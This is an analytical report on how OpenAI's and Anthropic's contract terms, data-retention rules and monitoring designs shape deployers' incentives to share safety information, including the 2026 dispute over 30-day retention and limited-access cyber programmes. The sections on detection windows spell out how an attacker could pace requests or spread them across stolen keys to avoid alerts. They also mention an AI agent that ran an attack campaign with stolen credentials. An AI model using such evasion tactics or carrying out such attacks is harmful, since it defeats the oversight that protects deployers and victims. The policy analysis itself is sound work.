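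Customers who get reduced monitoring from OpenAI must accept responsibility for their users' conduct, but this adds little to their obligations because the May 2025 agreement already made every customer responsible for what its users did. The bigger change is in who holds the evidence. OpenAI no longer holds the text of a suspicious request, so the deployer may have the only copy. A careful deployer would respond by monitoring its own users, but one that mainly worries about creating evidence could accept the responsibility and keep no logs.

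Some deployers end up with reduced monitoring because they want to store data outside the United States. To store data in Canada, Japan or any other non-US region, a customer needs OpenAI's approval for different retention controls, which in most of these regions means reduced monitoring or zero data retention. A Canadian company that only wants its data stored in Canada must therefore also take its prompts out of OpenAI's ordinary abuse logs. In Europe, customers can instead use one of two arrangements under which OpenAI still keeps some content.

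OpenAI has also reserved the right to withdraw these privileges from particular customers, model by model, where reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". Under this provision, which it calls Safety Retention, it may store content that its classifiers flag as a possible violation and have people read it. Under a separate arrangement, it stores the customer's content in encrypted form and doesn't let human reviewers see it unless the law requires a review.

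In both cases OpenAI must notify the customer in writing beforehand. This does little harm if the culprit is one of the deployer's users, since the notice goes to the deployer, but a deployer that is itself the culprit can stop or move elsewhere once notified. The power also applies only from the notice onwards, so OpenAI can use it to catch a continuing campaign but not to recover the unstored prompts needed to reconstruct a past accident.

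Under the zero-retention agreements that Anthropic describes for its API, it still retains the results of its safety classifiers, so it can see that something was flagged but can't read the content. To follow up, Anthropic can ask the customer for information about its use of the service, and its commercial terms require the customer to cooperate with reasonable requests. Anthropic overrides zero retention altogether for its most capable models, which led to the dispute of 2026.

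The duty to answer is the closest either company's standard terms come to a promise to share safety information. But its usefulness depends on the deployer's records, and Anthropic's commercial terms set no minimum period for keeping them, so a deployer that logs nothing can truthfully answer that it doesn't know.

### What deployers have to report

Anthropic's terms require a customer to tell Anthropic promptly if it believes that someone has compromised its account, for example by stealing its access key. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement had a similar rule for unauthorised access.

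Suppose instead that nothing is stolen, but the assistant misreads an invoice and drafts a payment to the wrong supplier, and the building firm loses $40,000. Neither clause requires the software company to tell the developer. Developers have asked for reports of attacks on their own services, which they would want for ordinary security reasons, but not for reports of most failures from which they might learn about the model.

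The duty also depends on whether the customer believes it has an intruder. The clause does not require the customer to look for intruders, and a company that never looks will seldom believe it has one. Shavell's work on information predicts the same weakness for a deployer that can't pay for the harm it causes.

Lawyers have suggested broader duties. Mayer Brown's *Artificial Intelligence Provisions in Technology Contracting* (2025) proposes that a developer require deployers to report any bias they find in a system, so that the developer can correct it. In return, a deployer might ask the developer to audit the system regularly for bias and explain how the system reaches decisions. The law firm had in mind American state laws against algorithmic discrimination, which give both companies a reason to want these terms. A developer could use the same kind of clause to ask for reports of other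 errors, such as wrong payments.

Contracts can also help companies avoid cooperation. Under the EU's AI Act, a deployer that modifies a system may become its new provider, and the original provider must then help the deployer comply with the law. Mayer Brown points out that the original provider can avoid this duty by prohibiting modifications.

### Suspension

A developer that wants a deployer to do something will usually threaten to cut off its access before threatening to sue. Anthropic can suspend a customer if it reasonably believes that the customer, or any of the customer's users, is breaking Anthropic's usage policy, and it accepts no liability for the customer's resulting losses. For the accounting-software company, one fraudster among thousands of users could in principle cause every client's assistant to stop working. That is a strong reason to screen users, and it is stronger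 for a company whose whole product depends on one model.

The threat of suspension also discourages reporting. If the software company finds the fraudster and tells Anthropic, it has reported a violation that allows Anthropic to suspend its access. In practice a developer would be foolish to punish a customer for this, and Anthropic promises to restore access as soon as reasonably possible once the customer has fixed the problem. But Anthropic doesn't promise in its terms to spare customers that report violations, and a cautious legal department may advise the company to close the fraudster's account without telling Anthropic.

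OpenAI's 2025 agreement dealt with this somewhat better. OpenAI could ask the customer to suspend the individual user, and would act itself only if the customer failed to do so promptly. In a security emergency, OpenAI agreed to make reasonable efforts to keep any suspension narrow. A deployer has less to fear from reporting a user if it expects to lose only that user's account than if it might lose its whole service.

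That agreement also contained a rare provision for people outside the contract. After suspending or terminating a customer, OpenAI could keep abusive content and share information about it where reasonably necessary to protect a third party from harm. OpenAI could therefore warn a hospital, for example, but did not have to.

### Testing the model

OpenAI allows customers to use its models for evaluation and benchmarking, but bans "unsolicited safety testing" and circumventing its safeguards. An accounting-software company can therefore measure how often an assistant built on OpenAI's model misreads invoices. But testing whether a malicious invoice could trick the assistant into emailing the ledger to a stranger might require the company to try to defeat the model's safeguards. OpenAI's policy also does not define which safety testing counts as "unsolicited".

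Without the ban, an attacker whom OpenAI catches could claim to be a tester. OpenAI grants approved partners exceptions case by case. But a deployer that finds a serious weakness through unauthorized testing has a reason not to report it, because a full report would reveal the testing. National Law Review's *Updating the Boilerplate and Post-Signature Governance* (2026), by contrast, recommends that customers obtain a contractual right to run red-team tests, in which testers deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses.

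Data retention rules also hinder evaluations. OpenAI's evaluation tool stores its data until the customer deletes it, even for customers with zero data retention. A law firm that has promised its clients it will store nothing can't use the tool on real client material.

Companies that try early versions also give up most of their protection. OpenAI excludes beta services from its indemnities. Anthropic does too, and it caps its liability for beta services at $1,000 or the customer's fees over the past year, whichever is less. If the software company pays $1 million a year, it could ordinarily recover up to $1 million from Anthropic, but no more than $1,000 for losses from a beta service. A sensible company would try the beta on invented invoices in an isolated system. This protects its clients, but the developer learns less about how the model behaves in real use.

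### Indemnities and safeguards

OpenAI's indemnity offers customers the clearest financial reward for keeping safeguards on. If someone sues a customer for copyright infringement over a model's output, OpenAI will cover the claim unless the customer or its users "disabled, ignored, or did not use" a relevant citation, filtering or safety feature.

Suppose the accounting-software company faces a 1% chance each year of a copyright claim that would cost it $5 million. The indemnity is worth $50,000 a year to the company, so it will keep the filter on unless switching it off would bring in more than that. OpenAI doesn't have to inspect anything until a claim arrives.

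The reward covers much less than the wording suggests. It covers only intellectual property claims and depends only on "relevant" features, which presumably means features that could have prevented the infringement. A deployer that switches off a filter against hacking requests would probably keep its copyright cover, and it would have no cover against a hacked hospital's claims even with the filter on. OpenAI also excludes output that the customer combines with other companies' products. Since the accounting program combines the model's output with its own software, OpenAI could dispute a claim even if every safeguard was on, so a deployer that already doubts its cover loses little by turning off the filter.

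Anthropic does not mention disabled safeguards in its indemnity, but it covers only use that follows its terms, and it has its own exclusion for combinations. The customer must also report a claim promptly and cooperate in the defence. If the customer fails to do so and this seriously damages the defence, Anthropic no longer has to pay. A deployer that wants to stay covered therefore has a reason to keep its records and hand them over, at least once someone has sued for infringement.

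Customers also indemnify developers. Suppose the hospital from the earlier example sues the developer as well as the software company. OpenAI's 2025 agreement made customers cover third-party claims related to any use that broke the agreement, without specifying whose use. OpenAI could have argued that this included use by a thief with a stolen key. Anthropic's version covers rule-breaking by the customer or its users, and defines users as the people to whom the customer makes its product available. A thief doesn't obviously fit that definition, but another clause makes the customer responsible for all activity under its account, so Anthropic and the software company could easily disagree about whether the indemnity applies.

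If the deployer can pay, such an indemnity gives it more reason to prevent the attack, because the deployer bears the developer's losses as well as its own. The developer therefore has less reason to offer a discount in exchange for logs.

### What the caps limit

Both companies cap ordinary liability, their own and the customer's, at the customer's fees over the previous 12 months. If a deployer that pays $2,000 a year refused to answer Anthropic's questions about a suspicious pattern of use, Anthropic could recover at most $2,000 for the breach, even if it could prove that the refusal caused it a direct loss. Suing over withheld safety information is therefore rarely worthwhile, which is another reason suspension matters more in practice. The cap does not apply to the indemnities, so the same deployer could owe Anthropic millions if an outsider sued over the deployer's misuse of the model.

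OpenAI's 2025 agreement added a penalty for undermining safeguards. Neither party was normally liable for the other's indirect losses, such as lost profits, but a customer that broke the usage restrictions, for instance by bypassing safety measures, lost that protection. The overall cap on liability still applied unless the customer had been grossly negligent or had acted wilfully, as a company that deliberately defeats a safeguard may well have.

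### Paying for data

OpenAI gives free daily usage to customers that share their traffic, which is the most direct payment for data in the published terms. Customers join Anthropic's Development Partner Program by switching on a data-sharing setting, but the clause that sets up the program includes no discount or credit.

Both companies reserve the right to train models on data that customers share voluntarily. This matters for deployers that compete with their suppliers. An AI programming company might be willing to let Anthropic study its traffic for signs of misuse, but not to help train a model for Claude Code. Neither arrangement lets it share data for the first purpose only. Developers already keep data for safety purposes under the standard terms without paying for it, so they have little reason to offer a separate price for safety data.

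### What lawyers ask for in negotiations

Larger customers can negotiate, and legal commentary from 2026 indicates what each side wants. The National Law Review article, written for customers, recommends capping liability at a multiple of fees that depends on how sensitive the data is and how foreseeable the harm is. It also recommends excluding the supplier's indemnities from the cap, so that the customer doesn't have to cover an injured third party's damages above it. As a compromise, it suggests a "supercap", a higher limit for particular kinds of harm such as data breaches or injury to third parties.

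Suppliers reply that unlimited liability is out of proportion to their fees, and that a customer's own data and decisions affect the result. Morgan Lewis' *AI Deliverables and Liability* sets out both positions and recommends that each party bear the risks it controls. Its examples are reports and software that a supplier makes with AI. It notes that broad disclaimers remain common for standardised AI products.

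Morgan Lewis would also let a supplier refuse claims caused by the customer's failure to carry out an agreed safeguard, such as human review. This would reward careful conduct in areas well beyond copyright. The companies could also count forwarding safety alerts as an agreed safeguard, or offer a supercap to deployers that share data, although neither article proposes this.

A supercap might not be enough by itself to persuade a deployer to share its data. Suppose a deployer pays $1 million a year, and the developer raises its liability cap from $1 million to $5 million in return for the data. If the chance of an accident is 1% a year, the additional $4 million of cover is worth at most $40,000 a year, while sharing cost the deployer in the earlier example $200,000. If that deployer had $10 million and owed victims $50 million, it would gain nothing from the higher cap because the extra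 money would go to the victims.

Audit rights could do more to encourage cooperation, because they address a deployer's reason for refusing to share data. The National Law Review article recommends that customers obtain the right to audit a supplier's security and data processing, along with notice of safety incidents and model updates. A programming company would risk less by sharing its traffic with Anthropic if it could check that the Claude Code team had no access to it. Developers have good reasons to resist thousands of separate inspections, some of which might expose other customers' data. OpenAI's 2025 agreement instead offered a copy of an independent auditor's report on its security controls. This is less work for both sides, but it doesn't show whether a developer keeps a customer's traffic away from its own product teams.

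### How the terms have changed since 2023

The Future of Life Institute's *Can we rely on information sharing?* (2023) compared the terms of five developers: OpenAI, Meta, Google, Anthropic and Inflection AI. All five supplied their models "as is", disclaimed any warranty of quality or accuracy, and excluded most kinds of damages. According to the paper's table, four of them capped their liability at $200 or less, or at the price the customer had paid, but according to its text, all five did.

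The institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, was answering people who argued that if the EU's AI Act regulated only deployers, deployers would buy only from developers that gave them enough safety information. The institute showed that developers were making no enforceable promises to provide that information. They may still have provided it, since a company can publish test results without guaranteeing them. But a deployer that relied on those results and suffered a loss would have had little to claim.

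Anthropic's terms on who covers legal claims have since become more generous to customers, though it still supplies its models "as is". In 2023, the institute found, Anthropic required API customers to cover essentially any claim related to their access, even if they had followed the rules. It now asks them to cover claims about their inputs or their violations of the rules, and it covers intellectual property claims itself. One would expect this change if business customers worried about copyright suits and pressed for protection, but the terms alone can't establish the reason.

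Published terms also show only part of what large deployers agree to. A bank may have negotiated higher liability caps and fuller incident reporting, or less monitoring than any small customer could get. Court records are unlikely to reveal these negotiated terms, because OpenAI and Anthropic both send contract disputes to arbitration, which is usually private. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the published terms how often OpenAI has withdrawn zero data retention from a customer, or whether any deployer has lost an indemnity because it switched off a filter.

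## The 2026 dispute over 30-day data retention

In June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention on its strongest models. Companies that had used Claude under that arrangement had to let their prompts and outputs be stored for 30 days if they wanted Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, whichever cloud they bought them through. The episode is the closest public test of whether a developer can obtain monitoring data by making it a condition of access to a better model. Twelve weeks later Anthropic announced a replacement that would let customers keep the data themselves, and on 23 November it opened a first version to eligible customers.

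It is not clear that the condition failed. Anthropic kept part of it, and other events in the same months could also explain why customers held back.

### What Anthropic required

The rule applies to what Anthropic calls covered models, whose abilities in areas such as programming and cybersecurity go well beyond those of earlier models and would make misuse more dangerous. Anthropic decides which models qualify. It first applied the rule to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June, and has since added their 5.1 versions (31 August) and 5.2 versions (9 November). Deployers planning products around future Claude models can probably expect the rule to cover each new top model.

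Anthropic said it retained the data because some attacks become visible only when software compares many requests. It limited what its staff could do with the data and logged each time an approved reviewer opened a stored conversation. Reviewers could not alter the log. Eligible customers could add their own encryption keys and receive records of who had accessed their data.

Most customers saw no change, because Anthropic already stored their prompts and outputs. The rule affected only companies with zero-retention arrangements, which presumably had the most to lose from sharing. Even if half of them had refused, that would be weak evidence of how an ordinary deployer responds to the same condition.

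These companies could also accept the rule for only some of their work. A customer on Anthropic's own platform could turn on retention for just one workspace, and a customer on Microsoft's cloud could open a separate subscription. A bank could therefore let its staff use Fable 5 to summarise public filings and an older Claude model, still under zero retention, for client accounts. Anthropic would get 30 days of data only from the work the bank minded sharing least. This matters little for catching thieves, since someone who steals a key to the Fable 5 workspace still leaves a trace there, but it matters more to anyone who wants to learn how the model behaves on the bank's sensitive work.

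### Where the data went on Amazon's cloud

Accounts differ on who kept the data. Metz wrote in a Bloomberg article, *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, that Anthropic had said it would retain all customer data for these models. That was right for customers who bought directly from Anthropic. But in instructions online by late July, Anthropic told Bedrock customers that retained data "stays in AWS" and customers of Google's equivalent service that their data stays with Google. The statement about Bedrock fits AWS's documentation, according to which model developers cannot access the accounts where their models run. Anthropic explained how to turn on retention in Microsoft's service, Foundry, but did not specify where the data went.

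On Bedrock, AWS kept up to 30 days of traffic from each customer that accepted the rule, and Anthropic could not read the text. Companies that distrusted Anthropic could use Fable 5 from the start by buying it from a cloud provider that may already have held their files. Anthropic nevertheless built its replacement to work on Bedrock too, which suggests that leaving the data with AWS had not satisfied everyone. Some customers may have objected to review by AWS's staff or to any copy outside their own control.

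### How customers responded

Banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models, according to Willing. Microsoft restricted its own employees' use of them while selling Fable 5 to customers through Foundry. These positions are compatible because each customer decides whether to accept storage, while the stored prompts of Microsoft's engineers may contain Microsoft's own code.

ARC Prize, a non-profit that measures AI models' reasoning with puzzles, some of which it keeps secret, refused to run its private tests under the rule. These tests work only while developers haven't seen the puzzles, because a model trained on them could score well without reasoning any better. Anthropic had promised not to train on the stored data, but ARC Prize would have had to rely on that promise, and it could not make a leaked puzzle secret again. A rule meant to improve monitoring after release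 thus prevented an independent test of Anthropic's model. Other outside evaluators with secret test material would face the same problem unless the developer exempts them.

Nobody has published a count of the companies that refused. The customers Anthropic consulted on an alternative included every US bank that regulators class as globally systemically important. Help Net Security noted in *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) that the customers consulted were large buyers who had chosen to take part, and that their feedback was not a survey of the market.

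Metz quotes a report in which Anthropic predicted that the policy would be unpopular and could "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)". OpenAI did not follow, and on 19 August it previewed Private Safety Processing, a way to look for misuse across many requests while keeping zero data retention. OpenAI presented this as continuing an existing promise, and said that customers of other recent models had been required to let their supplier keep sensitive content.

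Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that OpenAI, like Anthropic, said it needs some context over time to detect risks. The two companies disagreed about whether the developer's staff should ever be able to read that context.

On 1 September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers store the data in their own cloud accounts. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero retention. This exception covers only a company's internal applications, so the accounting-software company from the earlier examples would need separate terms because it sells its product to others. Anthropic can withdraw the exception, and its usage policy and checks on individual requests still apply.

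For almost three months, Anthropic allowed some companies to use its covered models without the monitoring it had described in June as necessary. It may have judged that companies it had vetted posed little risk, but vetting a customer does not stop thieves who use that customer's credentials, a threat Anthropic had warned about. The commercial cost of making customers wait is at least as plausible an explanation.

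### What can be inferred from the retreat

Suppose a deployer values Fable 5 at *v*_F a year, values the best model it can use without retention at *v*_A, and bears a cost *c* from letting someone else store its data. It accepts the rule if

*v*_F − *v*_A > *c*.

The developer's leverage is therefore limited to how much more its model is worth to the deployer than the next-best option. Suppose data retention costs a deployer $200,000 a year in staff time and lost confidentiality. If Fable 5 is worth $500,000 more to the deployer than an older Claude model, the deployer accepts the rule. If a rival then offers a model with zero retention that is worth only $100,000 less than Fable 5, the deployer refuses. Anthropic also reduced its own leverage by choosing not to apply the rule to the latest version of Opus, another of its model lines, a choice reported in Engadget's *Anthropic softens its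 data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*.

For a bank that has promised its clients not to store their data elsewhere, *c* may be so high that no lead would be enough. Such a bank would have refused from June, whatever OpenAI did. A company with fewer such obligations would have left only when it found a good alternative. Monthly adoption figures by industry could show which kind of customer mattered more, but neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners have published any.

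OpenAI's preview can't have started the work on the new design. It came only 13 days before Anthropic's announcement, and according to Help Net Security, eight members of the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, a group that includes the security chiefs of the largest US banks, had spent months on the design by 1 September. The preview may have hastened the announcement or persuaded Anthropic to offer zero retention in the meantime. Competition could still have mattered from the beginning, because OpenAI already offered zero retention in June.

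An export-control order also took Fable 5 off the market from 12 June, three days after its release, until 1 July. The model was therefore unavailable for 19 of the 84 days between the rule and the announcement of its replacement. A company that held back in July may have feared that the model would disappear again. Later sales would be just as hard to interpret, because Anthropic released Fable 5.1 alongside the new storage plan and, as Willing reported, was also responding to complaints about price and safeguards. Anthropic had also just sold shares to the public when the first version appeared in November, and a company preparing to sell shares has an additional reason to settle a dispute with its largest customers.

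Anthropic could probably estimate the rule's effect on adoption from its own records. The rule changed the terms only for customers with zero retention, and it applied to Fable but not to the latest Opus. Suppose 70% of ordinary customers adopted Opus and 60% adopted Fable, while among zero-retention customers the figures were 65% and 35%. The drop from Opus to Fable would be 10 points for ordinary customers and 30 for zero-retention customers, and the 20-point difference would roughly measure how much the rule reduced adoption. This comparison would remove the influence of price and anything else that affected both groups equally. It wouldn't fully remove the effect of the suspension if regulated companies are more nervous about losing a supplier.

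Anthropic was willing to give up holding the data and having its own staff review it, but it still requires that 30 days of data be stored somewhere and that software scan it. In terms of the inequality, Anthropic reduced *c* instead of offering customers more in return, and it accepted less information as a result.

### How the replacements work

Suppose the accounting-software company qualifies for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. When the bookkeeper asks about an invoice, Fable 5 answers as usual. The system then writes an encrypted copy of the exchange to the software company's cloud account and deletes the temporary copy. Monitoring software later scans the stored exchanges together. If it finds a suspicious pattern, such as signs that someone is using a stolen key, it creates an alert called a Safety Case. The alert contains no prompts or outputs, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic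 wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026). On Bedrock and Google's cloud, the cloud provider runs the monitoring and the data never leaves the provider's environment.

OpenAI's design follows much the same steps. The table compares the version OpenAI offers to zero-retention customers with Anthropic's original rule and its replacement.

| | Anthropic's rule of June 2026 | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
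|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the data | Anthropic; AWS or Google on their own services | The customer | The customer, for 30 days |
| Who holds the encryption keys | Eligible customers could add their own | The customer controls the storage | The customer |
| What the software scans | Prompts and outputs from up to 30 days | Related interactions; period not stated | A rolling window of traffic; length not stated |
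| What the developer learns from an alert | On its own platform, approved staff could read the flagged text | The category and severity | That there is an alert, with some metadata but no text |
| Who reviews the content | Approved Anthropic staff; AWS on Bedrock | The customer, which may share it with OpenAI | The customer, which reports back to Anthropic |
| Who pays | Anthropic's policy mentions no charge | The customer provides storage; OpenAI's preview gives no price | The customer pays its cloud provider; Anthropic charges nothing |

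Storage should be cheap. Metz reports that Jon Turow, Anthropic's head of safeguards for its most advanced models, expects the fees to be "immaterial" next to what customers already pay for cloud storage. By a rough calculation, a deployer that processes a billion tokens a day, at about four bytes each, would accumulate around 120 gigabytes over 30 days and pay a few dollars a month to store it at ordinary cloud prices. Reading and writing the data would add to the cost, but the larger expense is likely to be the staff who deal with alerts.

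OpenAI also has a version in which it stores the content itself. In August it said customers would hold the keys to this storage. Its November terms allow human review where the law requires it, but it is unclear how OpenAI could carry out that review if customers hold the keys. This exception may apply only to suspected images of child abuse.

Both systems were still limited in late November. *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reported that Private Safety Processing had begun to roll out in September but had reached only a small group of companies, with no date for a wider launch. *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*, by Abdullahi, reported that Anthropic's system covers ordinary requests to its models but not uploaded files, batch job results or the session data of agents that Anthropic hosts.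 It also excludes workspaces set up to comply with HIPAA, the American health-privacy law. Some of the healthcare providers that could not accept the June rule may therefore still be waiting.

A customer that holds the encryption keys must still let the monitoring software decrypt its data, because the software cannot find patterns in encrypted text. The companies' promises therefore mainly cover which people can see the content and what the software sends back. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, told CBINEWS (*OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用*, 2026) that OpenAI's architecture was entirely feasible and that the difficulty was verifying it. A deployer can check its own access logs to see when the software opened a file, but it would need something closer to an audit to find out what the software then sent to a supplier that also competes with the deployer.

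OpenAI plans to go further. In November, it began limited testing of Private Inference, which runs the model inside isolated hardware so that prompts stay hidden from OpenAI even during processing. If this becomes common, more of what models do will be readable only in deployers' records.

### What a deployer does with an alert

Gogia said in August that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to keep the details of the case and the supplier to keep the alert. By November, Anthropic had largely adopted OpenAI's position. Under this arrangement, the developer learns that something may be wrong, but the deployer decides how much more to reveal, so the deployer's incentives to hide or share evidence still matter.

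OpenAI's design lets the company act on an alert's category and severity without seeing any text. A customer that thinks OpenAI has made a mistake can send the relevant content with its appeal. This gives innocent deployers a reason to disclose and makes silence look suspicious. But a law firm may stay silent because the flagged text is privileged, and OpenAI can't distinguish that firm from a customer hiding an attack. The manufacturer in Hay and Spier's model faces the same difficulty.

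According to Abdullahi, Anthropic goes further by asking the customer's security team to review flagged transcripts and report back, within seven days on Anthropic's own platform. Disclosure is therefore not wholly voluntary, but Anthropic sees only metadata and can't check the report against the transcripts. A deployer that fears being suspended can close a fraudster's account and tell Anthropic that the alert was a false alarm.

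Anthropic might be able to catch large deployers that habitually dismiss real misuse as false alarms. Suppose one alert in ten turns out to be real misuse. The chance that 50 independent alerts are all false is 0.9⁵⁰, or about one in 200, so a bank that dismisses 50 in a row deserves a closer look. Anthropic could conclude little from a small deployer dismissing five in a row, because that would happen 59% of the time with honest answers. The check also assumes that every deployer has the same rate of real misuse, but a company with unusually careful users may really have 50 false alarms in a row.

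Deployers may find it hard to review an alert. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), which drew on Anthropic's documentation, reported that the stored records can include the model's reasoning as well as prompts and outputs, and that the customer's own staff cannot read them directly. The alert lists the identifiers of the relevant transcripts, so a deployer that keeps its own readable logs could find them there. But the deployers most worried about creating evidence are the least likely to have such logs.

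When the system alerts a deployer, it also alerts Anthropic, so a deployer that did nothing couldn't credibly claim later that it had no warning. This gives deployers that use the system a reason to investigate promptly, but it also gives nervous deployers a reason to avoid the system and stay with an older Claude model under zero retention, where nobody looks for patterns across their requests.

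### How much misuse each design would catch

Neither company's announcements give a detection rate for the old or new arrangements. The nearest thing to evidence is an operation Anthropic described in September, in which an AI agent handed out attack tasks to other agents, kept stolen credentials between sessions, and targeted about 50 organisations. This shows that attacks of the kind Anthropic worries about do happen, but not that storing text for 30 days would catch more of them than a shorter period would. Help Net Security noted in September that Anthropic had not argued for 30 days in particular.

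The length of the scanning window could greatly affect how long an attacker needs to avoid detection. Suppose an attack takes 40 requests and the software raises an alert when it sees five related ones within its window. An attacker who knows this can avoid an alert by sending four requests per window. The attack would then take about nine months with a 30-day window, but nine days with a one-day window. Anthropic hasn't disclosed the length of its window. Turow told Metz that the software would carry out occasional 15-minute scans, which could refer to how long a scan lasts or how much traffic it covers.

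An attacker can also spread an attack across customers. With keys stolen from ten companies, the same attacker could send four requests through each and finish in a day. When Anthropic held the data itself, its software could in principle compare traffic from all ten. Each company's traffic now sits in its own account, so the software would have to combine signals from separate stores, and Anthropic has not said publicly whether it does. Alert metadata could help link attacks the software has already detected, but four requests in each account would not have triggered an alert.

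Removing Anthropic's reviewers may also make false alarms harder to diagnose. Anthropic acknowledged that human reviewers add value by confirming real misuse and clearing false alarms. Under the new design, it learns its false-alarm rate only from what customers report, and it has promised not to use the data to train its models or its misuse classifiers. If the software keeps mistaking a bank's routine security checks for an attack, Anthropic may see a series of dismissed alerts without being able to find out why.

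Anthropic could measure how many attacks it misses without using anyone's confidential data. It could arrange with a few customers to run mock attacks through their accounts, at different speeds and with different numbers of keys, and count how many produced an alert.

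## Limited-access programmes and testing before release

Some deployers already use Anthropic's and OpenAI's models to run mock attacks on their own networks and software, but not on the models' safeguards. For this they need models that other customers can't use, or versions that refuse fewer requests about hacking. The developers supply these to applicants who accept identity checks, security rules and, usually, monitoring. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company had declined to release generally.

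### Why developers limit a release

A developer's reason for limiting a release affects what people can learn from the release. Anthropic limited the release of Mythos Preview because the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and the company wanted defenders to have the model before attackers had a similar one. In an ordinary customer trial, a developer wants to know whether a product works. An accounting-software company, for example, might try a new assistant and report that it is slow. A pre-deployment evaluation can protect people only if a bad result can delay or change the release.

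Project Glasswing gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview from 7 April 2026. Anthropic limited access mainly for safety, and partners used the model to look for security flaws in their own systems. Anthropic announced at the start that it did not plan to make the model generally available, so the decision to withhold it didn't depend on what partners found.

The partners' experience could still have influenced Fable 5. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said the company had not yet developed safeguards strong and precise enough to release such abilities to everyone. Anthropic released Fable 5 a week later. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative and that Fable 5 might turn away some legitimate security work. Anthropic seems to have given up some precision to release the model.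 Its Glasswing updates from April to June reported no partner finding that shaped this choice.

### What members accept and receive

Glasswing began with eleven named partners, including Apple, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. About 150 organisations from more than 15 countries joined in June. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also received access. On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing into its three-tier Cyber Verification Program and moved existing partners into the highest tier.

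OpenAI started its programme in February with the announcement *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). The programme is now called Daybreak and has two tiers, Blue for defensive work and Red for authorised attacks and vulnerability research. The table draws on the two companies' announcements and help pages, including Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) and *Cyber Verification Program*.

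| | Project Glasswing, April to October 2026 | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | OpenAI's Daybreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can join | Organisations that Anthropic selected | Anyone doing defensive security work; only organisations for offensive testing | Individuals and organisations for Blue; only organisations for Red |
| Identity and security checks | Security requirements set by Anthropic | Photo ID for individuals, business registration for organisations, tighter security rules in higher tiers | Identity check and a physical security key for individuals; a separate review for organisations |
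| Permitted use | Defensive work on members' own and open-source software | Internal security work; client work needs separate approval | Internal work on systems the member owns or may test; no resale |
| Monitoring | No details at launch | Data retention, with some exemptions | No automatic right to zero data retention |
| Rewards | Up to $100 million in usage credits across the programme | Fewer blocks, Mythos models | Fewer refusals; specialised models in Red |
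| Reporting back | Partners share lessons with each other "to the extent they're able" | No general duty to report model failures | No general duty to report model failures |
| Participants | About 50, then about 200 | No figure given | Thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams planned in April |

Some of the conditions would help outsiders directly. Anthropic requires members to replace their API keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 its lowest tier no longer accepts long-lived keys. In the earlier hospital example, a thief could keep using the software company's key until someone noticed, but under the seven-day rule the key would stop working within a week. Anthropic can enforce some conditions automatically, because a workspace stays inactive until its settings meet the requirements. For others, such as background checks on a testing team, it relies on the member's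 word.

Members that use Claude through Google's Agent Platform now also have to turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model, which gives Anthropic data that stayed with Google under Anthropic's general retention rule. On Amazon Bedrock, which doesn't yet support the human review of alerts that the programme normally requires, Anthropic admits only organisations that already have an exemption from data retention. These organisations can use the programme's models with zero retention for internal work. Some of the customers with the fewest blocks may therefore be ones whose prompts Anthropic doesn't store.

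OpenAI, like Anthropic with Fable 5, makes monitoring a condition of access to GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model that requires its own approval. According to OpenAI, a project with zero data retention must set up Private Safety Processing before it can use the model. This arrangement preserves more of the deployer's confidentiality than Anthropic's does.

The monitoring matters because the safeguards block little in the higher tiers. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports the results of Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5 on ten simulated multi-stage attacks, with five attempts at each. For an ordinary customer, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. For a member of the lowest tier, they blocked 46 at some point and the other four succeeded. In the middle tier, Red Team Access, they blocked none and the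 model succeeded 34 times (68%). That is about the same as its success rate with no safeguards, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) puts at 67.6%.

Anthropic still blocks some requests in that tier, such as those to deploy ransomware. But for attacks like those in the test, safety depends on whether Anthropic has admitted the right people and whether it notices misuse by them or by someone who has stolen their account, and the experiment didn't measure either.

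### The published results

By 22 May, Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 software flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic. In October, the company reported a total of at least 129,000 verified flaws of all severities for April to July.

The later figure comes from a survey. ETV Bharat counts 33 reports and notes that the organisations sorted their findings in different ways. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* says the reports came from 33 organisations, or about one in six of the roughly 200 participants. According to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. That would be about right if the organisations that didn't answer found as many flaws as those that did, about 3,900 each. But organisations that found many flaws probably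 had more reason to answer, and if the others found only a tenth as many, the true total would be about 1.5 times the published one.

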